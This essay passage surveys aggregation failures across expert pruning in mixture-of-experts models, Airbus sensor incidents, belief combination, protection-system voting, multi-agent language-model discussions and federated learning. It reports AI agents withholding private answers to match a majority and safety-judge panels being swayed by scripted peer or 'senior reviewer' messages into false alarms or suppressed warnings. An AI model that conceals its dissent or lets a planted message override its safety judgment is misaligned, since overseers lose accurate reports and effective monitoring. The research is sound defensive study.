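For example, suppose an expert's output always has size 10, and its average router weight is 0.05 on English tokens and 0.40 on Lithuanian ones. Its importance is then 0.5 on English text and 4 on Lithuanian text. If REAP deletes every expert that scores below 1, this one is kept only when the calibration text contains Lithuanian. A mix of the two languages can be enough, because the average covers only the tokens that reach the expert. If 100 English and 900 Lithuanian tokens reach it, its importance is 3.65.

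### How the calibration text defines a minority

The Lithuanian study is strong evidence that the choice of calibration text caused the loss. The researchers kept the model and pruning method the same and changed the language of the text. Some of the texts were translations of the same parliamentary debates.

The evidence about which experts mattered is only correlational, as Rasymas and Kvedaras acknowledge. With English calibration, the deleted quarter of the experts had received 20.2% of the selections for Lithuanian tokens and 13.6% for English tokens. Lithuanian relied on few experts in the last layers. Its eight busiest handled 55–72% of its selections, compared with 19–39% for English, and English calibration deleted some of those eight. Pruned models that had lost more of their Lithuanian routing generally did worse in Lithuanian. But the researchers did not test whether restoring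 individual experts recovered accuracy, and among the models calibrated on English, the extra routing that Lithuanian lost did not predict how far it fell behind.

Pruning may do less damage in languages other than Lithuanian. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b and found that calibrating on English data preserved strong performance in seven languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras say that earlier work of this kind covered languages with plenty of training text. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent archive of web pages, compared with 42.6% for English.

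The choice of calibration text also affects how well a pruned model performs in different subjects. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) pruned 30% of the experts from a Qwen3.6 model using different calibration texts. On one programming test, the model scored 71.3% with a standard mixture of texts and 28.1% with general web text. On a second programming test, it scored 14.8% with the mixture and 52.4% with the web text, so two tests of the same skill can give opposite results about which text better preserves it. On a school mathematics test, the model scored slightly higher with the web text, 89.8% against 88.3%.

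Whether an expert is dispensable depends on the calibration text used to judge it. Whoever chooses that text decides which uses of the model count, and an expert that is essential for a use missing from the text may look unimportant. If the text contains no harmful requests, an expert that helps produce refusals could be misjudged in this way.

*RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the size of an expert's output is a poor guide to how much removing that expert would change the result. Suppose three equally weighted experts output 8, 3 and 10, with a mean of 7. Deleting the 3 moves the mean to 9, the largest change any single deletion would make. If the outputs are 8, 3 and −10, deleting the 3 makes the smallest change. The sizes are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only sizes and weights can identify the expert whose removal changes the mean least in both.

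RAZOR instead scores an expert by how much the layer's combined output would change without it, allowing for the expert that would take its place. An expert therefore scores higher if it differs from the others. In tests on two models, RAZOR's average over nine tasks was 2.1 to 5.6 points higher than REAP's. But the score still comes from calibration tokens, so RAZOR may still prune an expert whose usefulness doesn't show up in them.

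Pruning can also change how the router chooses among the remaining experts. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) compared the routing of a Qwen3 model before and after compression. In deeper layers, the router increasingly selected different experts from those the original model would have used. The paper recommends adjusting the router after compression, since choosing the right experts to keep is not enough.

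Few studies have measured safety directly after expert pruning. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, presented at a 2026 workshop, compressed two MoE models while varying the proportion of safety data. Methods that remove or merge experts were highly sensitive to this proportion, and one that merges experts was the least stable of all the methods tested. Storing the weights at lower precision was generally more stable but still changed the models' behaviour. Some heavily pruned models looked less erratic on certain fairness tests, although their answers to the same prompts had moved further from the original model's.

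## Redundant sensors and the outvoted correct instrument

Disagreements between measuring instruments are easier to study than disagreements between language models. Investigators can usually work out afterwards which instrument was correct and what the computers did with its readings, whereas it is often hard to establish which language model was right.

Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants carry several copies of important sensors. Satcom Guru (2019), a blog by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, explains that two sensors are enough to reveal a fault, because they disagree, and the system can then switch off whatever depends on them. To keep working, it needs a third sensor to break the tie.

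With *triple redundancy*, the computer takes the median of three readings, or a value on which at least two agree. Suppose the true value is 4.0 and two working sensors read 3.9 and 4.1. Whatever the third sensor reads, the median stays between 3.9 and 4.1, so the rule masks any single fault without having to identify it. But if two sensors stick at 4 while the true value rises to 15, the median is still 4. The computer can't distinguish this from a true value of 4 with a broken third sensor, because both can produce the readings 4, 4 and 15.

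Designers accept this because two independent faults rarely occur on the same flight. If each sensor fails independently on one flight in 10,000, two of the three fail together on about three flights in 100 million. A shared cause that disables two sensors on one flight in a million would be about 33 times as common as two independent failures.

### Perpignan, 2008

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The Airbus A320 measures the angle with three vanes on the fuselage, each connected to its own air data unit. In the usual mode, called *normal law*, the flight control computers use these measurements to stop pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall.

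On 27 November 2008, a crew from XL Airways Germany flew an A320 from Perpignan, in southern France, to check its systems before the airline returned it to Air New Zealand. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the French accident investigators, reports that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and never moved again. When the crew later tested the stall protection, they lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

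According to BEA findings reproduced by the aviation writer Albright, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude, fixing the vanes at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. They stuck at nearly the same moment and nearly the same angle, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

For the test, the captain let the aircraft slow down at about 3,000 feet and waited for the protection to take effect. It never did, because the stuck sensors still indicated the small angle of cruising flight. At 99 knots the stall warning sounded, which the Flight Safety Foundation attributes to sensor 3. That sensor's correct high reading was enough to sound the warning but not to activate the protection.

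In the pilots' forum thread *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, CONF iture, vilas and q8pilot (2015) discuss whether the computers had already rejected unit 3 without alerting the crew. The findings that Albright reproduces do not mention an earlier rejection, but they establish that at the first warning sensor 3 was working and the aircraft was still in normal law. The computers treated all three air data units as failed only after the stall, when violent rolling made the speed measurements diverge. The aircraft then changed to *direct law*, which has no stall protection.

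The crew had two clues, but neither identified the stuck sensors. The screen displayed the speeds at which the protections should activate, but the computers derived these from the stuck sensors, so the displayed speeds were too low and kept falling as the aircraft slowed. There was also a message, which nobody noticed, to check the aircraft's weight. It appeared because a weight estimate based on angle of attack no longer matched one based on fuel consumption.

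The crew could still have recovered the aircraft when the first warning sounded, 62 seconds before the recordings end. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The change to direct law switched the automatic trim off, and the crew did not act on a message to trim by hand.

The summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* quotes the BEA, which blamed an improvised test as well as the sensors. The crew did not use the minimum speeds in their own programme of checks, so they had no set speed at which to stop the test. They also ran it far below the 14,000 feet that Airbus specifies, and they had no training as test pilots. The frozen sensors disabled the stall protection, but the crew would probably have avoided the stall if they had stopped at the listed speed.

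### Pamplona, 2014

Six years later, the same kind of fault caused the opposite error. According to an interim report by the German accident investigators, BFU (2015), an Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board on 5 November 2014 when sensors 1 and 2 froze about a minute apart, both at roughly 4.5 degrees. The computers activated the protection when there was no danger of a stall.

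The BFU report explains how the flight control computers handled the three readings:

1. They compared each reading with the mean of all three, and rejected the air data unit of any sensor that was too far from it.
2. As long as they had not rejected unit 1 or unit 2, they calculated with those two and ignored unit 3.

Sensor 3 was working, but it had no effect on the protection even before the computers rejected it.

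The protection activates above a threshold angle that falls as the aircraft flies faster. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the threshold was 4.2 degrees, slightly below the frozen readings, so the computers lowered the nose. The dive increased the speed, which lowered the threshold further. The aircraft sank from nearly 31,000 feet to 27,000, at up to 4,000 feet per minute, before the commander levelled it by pulling the sidestick all the way back.

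The computers did not reject unit 3 until 62 seconds after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, so the rejection did not start the dive. But it removed the one correct reading from the comparison. Their method made the rejection almost inevitable. If two sensors are stuck at 4.5 and the third reads x, the mean is 4.5 + (x − 4.5)/3. The third sensor is twice as far from the mean as each stuck sensor, so it is the first to cross any threshold.

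The pilots saw the band that marks the protection speeds rise unusually fast on their displays. They also got a fault message that named sensor 3, the only one working. Switching off unit 3 changed nothing, and they found no suitable procedure in their handbook. For almost an hour, the commander had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

The operator's technicians on the ground found the solution. The aircraft had automatically sent them all three readings, from which they suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. On their advice, the crew switched off unit 2. Because the computers had already rejected unit 3, the computers then changed to *alternate law*, in which this protection does not operate, and the controls returned to normal. The technicians used readings from the same sensors as the computers, but they looked at each reading separately and considered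 that the majority might be wrong.

A median would not have prevented the dive, because the median of two frozen readings and a correct one is a frozen reading. A rule that switched off the protection whenever any sensor disagreed might have prevented it, but any single sensor fault would then have disabled the protection.

### What regulators changed

After the Perpignan accident, the BEA recommended that regulators require equipment tests to reproduce how a part is mounted on the aircraft. The manufacturers' waterproofing tests of the sensors had not done this, although the BEA did not consider it a cause of the accident.

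Before the Pamplona incident, the EU's aviation safety agency had published an emergency procedure for a fast-moving protection band, which told crews to keep one air data unit on and turn the other two off (EASA, 2012). In December 2014, a month after the incident, Airbus issued a procedure that also switches off two units, and EASA made it mandatory the next day. Crews don't need to work out which sensor is right, because the procedure disables the protection entirely.

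EASA later required airlines to replace certain sensor models that were more susceptible to bad weather, and the US Department of Transportation published a similar rule. A separate notice from the department requires newer flight control computers that better detect blocked sensors, including when several are blocked at once.

Satcom Guru argues for testing each sensor on its own. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 each began with a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. In the first crash, according to Satcom Guru, the sensor's error was so large that a check during the take-off run would have exposed it. With such checks in place, a third sensor might add little. A vane frozen at a plausible angle is harder to catch, but it is suspicious if it does not move during several minutes of manoeuvring.

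In another thread on the same pilots' forum, *Airbus crash/training flight*, PBL (2010) argued that nobody knows a reliable general way to detect that two of three sensors are wrong. Engineers can add a detector for a particular fault, such as water in the casing, but each detector is another part that can fail.

### Validation gates

Instead of comparing sensors with one another, a computer can compare each with a prediction. Many navigation systems use a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next measurement from earlier ones and a model of how the vehicle moves, and then corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives. Engineers often add a *validation gate*, which discards readings that are too far from the prediction. The filter accepts a reading only if

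(reading − prediction)² / S ≤ g²

Here S is the expected variance of the difference, which combines sensor noise and the uncertainty in the filter's prediction, and g is often 3. For example, if the prediction is 4 degrees, S is 0.25 and a sensor reads 15 degrees, then (15 − 4)² / 0.25 = 484. This exceeds 3² = 9, so the filter discards the reading.

If errors follow a bell curve, this gate discards only about 0.3% of good readings, but it can also discard correct readings when the prediction is wrong. For example, a filter that has been accepting readings from two frozen sensors predicts about 4 degrees and discards the correct reading of 15. Each frozen reading it accepts also lowers the filter's estimated uncertainty, which shrinks S and narrows the gate. A slow drift can have the same result because each step is small enough to pass. If the filter accepts no readings for a while, its uncertainty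 should grow until the gate is wide enough to accept the correct reading again, but only if its model describes that uncertainty properly. A run of rejections from one sensor is worth reporting to the operator because the filter may be wrong.

A filter can also fail because of timing. In October 2008, one air data unit on an Airbus A330 off Western Australia produced false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. The flight computers responded to a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike at the end of that period got through. The aircraft pitched down sharply, injuring more than 100 people. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold. The revised software also checks each unit for inconsistent or oscillating readings and can reject a unit for the rest of the flight.

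A prediction is most useful as a check when it doesn't depend on the sensors it is checking. Airbus and the Delft University of Technology worked on this from 2022 to 2024. According to EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*, the aim was to detect or withstand several consistent, simultaneous sensor faults, which existing cross-checks can miss. In related work at Delft, *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures* runs three estimators in parallel and takes their median. In an Airbus simulator, this method recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack even when all the physical sensors had faults, though the faults differed between sensors.

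### Zadeh's two doctors

Some systems combine degrees of belief instead of measurements. In *Dempster–Shafer theory*, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, each source divides a total *mass* of 1 among sets of possibilities. Mass on the set "meningitis or concussion" means that the source cannot tell these two apart. *Dempster's rule* combines two independent sources:

combined mass of A = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), summed over all pairs B and C whose overlap is exactly A

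K is the *conflict*, the sum of the products m₁(B) × m₂(C) for all pairs B and C that have no possibility in common. The rule drops these products and divides the rest by 1 − K, so the masses add up to 1 again.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected to this step in 1979 with an example about two doctors who examine the same patient.

| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Product | Combined mass |
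|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The conflict is 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 and the result is certainty about a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. The output would be the same if both had been sure of a tumour from the start, so it doesn't show that their reports almost totally disagreed.

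Rolf Haenni and other defenders of the rule reply that the answer follows from the inputs. Doctor 1 has ruled out concussion and doctor 2 has ruled out meningitis. If both are completely reliable and the list of diagnoses is complete, only a tumour remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer because, as in a logarithmic pool, a single zero eliminates a diagnosis regardless of the other inputs. On this view, the mistake is assigning zeros. If each doctor had given 0.98 to the preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others, the combined mass on a tumour would be only 0.5%.

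Shafer's theory handles unreliable sources by *discounting* them. An operator who trusts each doctor 90% multiplies each doctor's masses by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 47% each and a tumour 1%, and leaves 5% undecided. This works well in the example, but someone has to choose the discount.

Ronald Yager proposed changing the rule to move the conflict to "any of the three", which gives a mass of 0.0001 to a tumour and leaves 0.9999 undecided. That preserves the disagreement, but with three or more sources the result can depend on the order of combination. Philippe Smets preferred to leave the conflict unnormalised, because it may be a sign that the right diagnosis is missing from the list. An engineer who keeps Dempster's rule can get part of this benefit by reporting K and not acting on a result when K is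 close to 1.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The vanes froze from the same physical cause. Software designers hoped to avoid shared faults through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a computer takes a vote on their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

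Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 times would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

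Voting still helped. By these counts, a single program fails on about 700 inputs in a million, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs fail together on about 37 in a million. If failures were independent, the second figure would be about one in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 19, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

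In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that programs could fail together even when their programmers had made different mistakes, because some inputs were hard to handle correctly by any method. Advocates of N-version programming objected that students working on one small problem are not a fair test of industrial practice. The experiment does not establish how large the effect is elsewhere, but it shows that programs written by different people will not necessarily fail independently.

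### How protection systems choose their votes

A nuclear reactor or chemical plant has a protection system that shuts it down, or *trips* it, when a measurement such as pressure becomes dangerous. Several separate channels each measure the quantity and vote on whether to trip. A missed trip can be catastrophic, but operators also want few needless trips, because these interrupt production and put equipment through sudden changes of temperature and pressure.

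The table compares common arrangements of hypothetical channels that each miss 1% of dangers and give a false alarm in 1% of safe checks. The middle columns assume the channels err independently. The last column assumes that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that disables every channel at once.

| Trips needed | Needless trips | Dangers missed | Dangers missed with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
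| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% | 0.05% |

One-of-two voting misses the fewest dangers for the money, but it doubles the needless trips. Two-of-three voting cuts both errors by a factor of more than 30, which is why it is popular in industry. A fourth channel reduces missed dangers again and makes maintenance easier. If technicians take one of three channels out of service and the system ignores it, both remaining channels must agree, and the plant misses 2% of dangers. If they set the absent channel to "trip" instead, either remaining channel can shut the plant down. With four channels, the system can ignore one and still use two-of-three voting, which is why many reactors have four.

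Designers also decide in advance how a broken channel should vote. In many systems, a channel that loses power, for example because its cable is cut, counts as a vote to shut down. This prevents some missed shutdowns but causes some needless ones, and it doesn't help when a broken sensor keeps sending a normal reading.

Shared causes remove most of the benefit of extra channels. With independent channels, two-of-four voting misses about 75 times fewer dangers than two-of-three, but in the last column it misses only a third fewer. Designers can gain more by measuring a second quantity, such as temperature as well as pressure, and letting either group of sensors trip the plant. A fault that disables every pressure sensor then leaves the temperature sensors working, and the pressure sensors can't outvote them.

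## AI agents that discuss before they decide

An AI *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can exchange messages with other agents. Unlike a pressure sensor, which reports its reading regardless of what other sensors report, an agent may leave out information it has or change its answer after reading the others'. When agents discuss before voting, a warning can therefore disappear before the vote.

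### Hidden profiles

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a *hidden profile*. The facts known to every member favour the wrong option, and each fact that favours the right option is known to only one member.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with three members and eleven equally convincing facts, seven for option A and four for option B. All three members know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each knows two more facts for A that the others don't. Each member therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, although the group has seven for A. A vote before discussion would be unanimous for B, and no weighting of the votes could correct it.

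A study tested whether discussion would help by having groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. Some groups read the full profiles, and 83% of these 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, a different two for each student. They also read at most two bad points for each rival. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A.

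The instructions had warned the students that others might have different information. Even so, in the groups whose facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Afterwards, students remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but no more of its bad points, which would have been new to them.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. In a group of ten, a fact known to everyone comes up 97% of the time, while the chance for a fact known to one member is still 30%.

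Later studies found the same pattern. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about facts all members knew than about facts only one member knew. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups still usually chose the inferior option when their members wanted the same thing and had money at stake, so lack of motivation does not seem to be the cause.

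### Groups of language models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test in which groups of four AI agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the facts were not hard to interpret.

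*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, accuracy after discussion averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. People also did worse in groups, though the gap was smaller. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5%, and people who had all the facts scored 60.4%.

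In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact is alarming alone, and the danger is clear only when someone combines them. A veto would not help, because no agent has a reason to use it until then.

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, Li and colleagues tested the largest groups on only five tasks.

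### Facts kept back and facts overruled

A group of agents can fail because nobody mentions the decisive fact, or because somebody mentions it and the others decide against it. To find out which was happening, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. These models could use the facts once they had them, so nearly all the earlier errors came from facts that nobody had mentioned.

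Mansuri, Wang and colleagues found in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) that a team's accuracy is roughly the rate at which members share enough facts to determine the answer, multiplied by the rate at which the team then answers correctly. GPT-4o-mini did better at sharing the facts and worse at answering correctly once they were shared. Models that reason at length before answering showed the opposite pattern, because they tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold the rest.

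Getting people to share more information may also not be enough to improve their decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested a language model as a facilitator for human groups. According to *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), members shared more information but made no better decisions. Groups also tend to give a fact more weight when more members know it, so a fact that only one member knew is at a disadvantage even after it has been mentioned.

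In one of the ten kinds of failure in the medical audit by Zhu and colleagues, an agent voices a correct minority view and the system overrules it. In the case of the enlarged ventricles, the agents playing a cardiologist and an internist outvoted the one playing a radiologist. The agent that wrote the conclusion noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but it followed the majority without checking the image again.

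Such suppression affected 5.11% of cases overall and was more frequent in later rounds. The rate was 3.75% the first time an agent summarised the discussion and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Longer discussion may not be the cause of this increase, because only about 310 of some 4,800 cases reached a second summary, and those were probably the most contested.

Always deferring to the relevant specialist would have prevented the error in the ventricles case, but the auditor also found that in 28.76% of cases, a system accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it, without checking the evidence. These role labels are only instructions in a prompt, so an agent labelled "radiologist" may be the same model as the other agents and no better at reading a scan.

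### How much silence a group can afford

Mansuri and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when a correct minority can win over a group. An agent whose private answer differs from the majority it sees does one of two things:

1. With probability c, the *withholding rate*, it states the majority's answer instead of its own. With probability a, its private answer then changes too.
2. Otherwise it states its own answer. Agents that see disagreement may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this turns wrong answers into right ones.

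Suppose nearly everyone starts out wrong. Each round then multiplies the number of agents whose private answer is right by

growth factor = 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The term c × a is the loss from agents that give in, and (1 − c) × γ is the gain from dissent that others can see. The minority grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires c to be below

critical withholding rate = γ / (γ + a)

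With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate is about 55%. If agents withhold 40% of the time, the correct minority grows by 16% per round. If they withhold 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17% per round, and the group settles on the wrong answer.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine language models. To measure an agent's private answer, they asked it the same question separately and told it that nobody would see the reply. They do not claim that this reveals a belief. The further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less it gained from discussion. This held on their own hidden profiles and on two of three other sets of tasks.

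Agents withheld their private answers less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Switching off a model's reasoning made discussion more useful, because its private answers then moved less readily to the majority's. In a follow-up test, forcing every agent to withhold its private answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forbidding withholding helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

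The equations track answers but not the facts behind them. They underestimate how often real teams recover from a wrong majority, which tends to happen when someone reveals a decisive fact.

### Conformity can create alarms

*Conformity* means changing an answer to match other people's. Ni and Zou's experiment, described in the first section, showed how it can remove a correct answer. Conformity can also produce warnings that no member of the group would have given alone.

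Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models judge whether content was safe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message from six invented peers. In one version the peers all gave the wrong label, and in another they all abstained. Hu and Qu then took a majority vote of the second judgments, with four votes needed to flag an item. The table shows the false alarms on harmless items.

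| Message before judging | Average model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

All six models called the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged it alone, but called it unsafe after reading the peers' opinions.

Voting made the result worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong. If six independent models each wrongly flag 87.5% of harmless items, at least four will flag the same harmless item 97% of the time. The actual figure was 100% because several models flagged nearly everything. Most of the error was present before the vote, and no correlation beyond the shared message is needed to explain the result.

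Peer pressure pushed models mainly toward "unsafe". When its peers disagreed with it, a model switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. These rates come from different mixes of models and items, so they are not strictly comparable. But they are consistent with the panel's miss rate, which rose only from 6.3% to 7.7% when the peers gave the wrong label.

A claim of authority suppressed warnings more effectively. When a supposed senior reviewer called harmful content safe, one model dropped 99.4% of its correct warnings and another 75.8%, while two others dropped none.

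An attacker gains more from a message that every member reads than from a vote. Controlling a majority vote would take four of the six members, but in this experiment a single message moved the whole panel. The peers were scripted, though, and the six models were fairly small. In tests of newer commercial models, the same kind of message made gpt-4.1-mini flag 8–20% of the harmless items it had first judged safe, and gpt-5.4-mini 12–58%, depending on the dataset.

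### The lone witness and the liar

Agents made more trusting, so that they don't ignore lone facts, may also believe false reports. Anthropic tested this danger in a second experiment. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. As that rate increased, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

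Anthropic points out that the two experiments call for opposite corrections. An agent that trusts everyone more will accept the lone witness's fact in a hidden profile, but also the scout's lies, while an agent that trusts everyone less will reject both.

An agent could tell the two situations apart by checking whether others contradict the report. The lying scout contradicts other scouts who observed the same thing. In a hidden profile, nobody contradicts the lone fact because the others know nothing about it. Their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not count against the fact. An agent that discounts contradicted reports, but not unconfirmed ones, could do well in both experiments. Mythos 5 did well in both, so the two skills are compatible.

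This rule has two weaknesses. A careful liar would invent facts that nobody else could check. A report can also be true when two sources contradict it, as the frozen sensors on the Airbus aircraft showed. Anthropic notes that human institutions make trust conditional in other ways. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness.

### Independent answers, assigned dissent and shared evidence

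The simplest protection against conformity is to collect every agent's answer before any agent sees the others'. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a vote on the first judgments would have kept false alarms at 21.6%. Conformity was harder to reverse afterwards. When they told one model to think independently, it returned to its original verdict in only 44% of the cases where it had switched.

Independent answers cannot solve a hidden profile, though, because every member starts with misleading facts. On three HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right less than 1% of the time before they talked. Writing down a first answer does not keep the later discussion from going wrong either. Stasser and Titus's students all recorded their preferences privately beforehand, and most of their groups still chose the wrong candidate.

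A second remedy is to assign an agent to disagree. When Li and colleagues did this with one agent in each group of four, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. These results come from only three tasks, so the figures are rough. An assigned dissenter objects whether or not it has evidence, so the objection itself is uninformative and helps only if it prompts an agent to reveal a useful fact.

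The evidence from human groups is also mixed. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with an advocacy procedure and found that advocacy brought out more of both the common and the unique facts. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups that began with their support split between the two inferior candidates chose the best candidate no more often than groups whose facts favoured a single rival. All seven groups that chose the best candidate despite divided facts had at least two members who preferred that candidate from the start.

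Exchanging evidence before conclusions has the strongest support. Li and colleagues tested a procedure with two stages:

1. **Exchange.** For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. **Decide.** Each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and then votes.

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Exchange, then decide |
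|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

The gains may be smaller elsewhere, since Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0% with ordinary discussion on the full set of tasks. The agents also chose from short lists of facts, whereas an agent with thousands of pages of logs would first have to recognise which line matters. Adding an agent that only summarised the others' disclosures helped less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 24.1%, because a summary cannot include a fact that nobody has mentioned.

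Sharing evidence also spreads false evidence. In one case from the medical audit, an agent chose the right answer but mistook a label in a photograph of a specimen for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the group unanimously settled on a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues' auditor found unsupported observations of this kind in 16.63% of cases. An agent that receives a surprising claim therefore needs access to the original image or record to check the claim before relying on it or dismissing it.

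## Requiring agreement when a member may be hostile

An agent with access to the original record can check a surprising claim, but many systems have to decide from the reports alone. If one member may be hostile, the aggregation rule should let an honest dissenter change the result and stop a saboteur from doing so. But the rule cannot distinguish the two, because both are outliers.

Suppose five members each report a number, and the right answer is the mean of the honest reports. Four members report 0 and the fifth reports 10. The right answer is 2 if the fifth member is honest and 0 if it is hostile. An aggregation rule receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it gives the same output, which must be wrong by at least 1 in one of them.

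### Combining updates from many clients

Researchers have studied this conflict most closely in *federated learning*, where many devices or institutions train one model together without sharing their data. Each participant, or *client*, uses its own data to compute an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's weights. A central server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and sends the new model back.

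Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no average, weighted or not, can tolerate even one hostile client, since that client can move the average as far as it likes. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the damage. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean, which the server applies to each weight separately. Blanchard and colleagues proposed *Krum*, which selects one client's whole update. If there are n clients, of which up to f may be hostile, each update gets the score

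score = sum of squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates

Krum returns the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2.

Suppose seven clients propose changing a weight by 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 5.0 and 5.2, and the server allows for two hostile clients. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the three nearest other updates. An update of 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.05, so Krum returns 1.0. The update of 5.0 scores about 29. The median is 1.1, and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end is 1.13, while the plain mean is 2.2. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean work as intended if the last two clients are attackers, but if those clients are the only two hospitals that treat a rare disease, the same rules remove nearly all of their contribution.

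### Excluding honest clients

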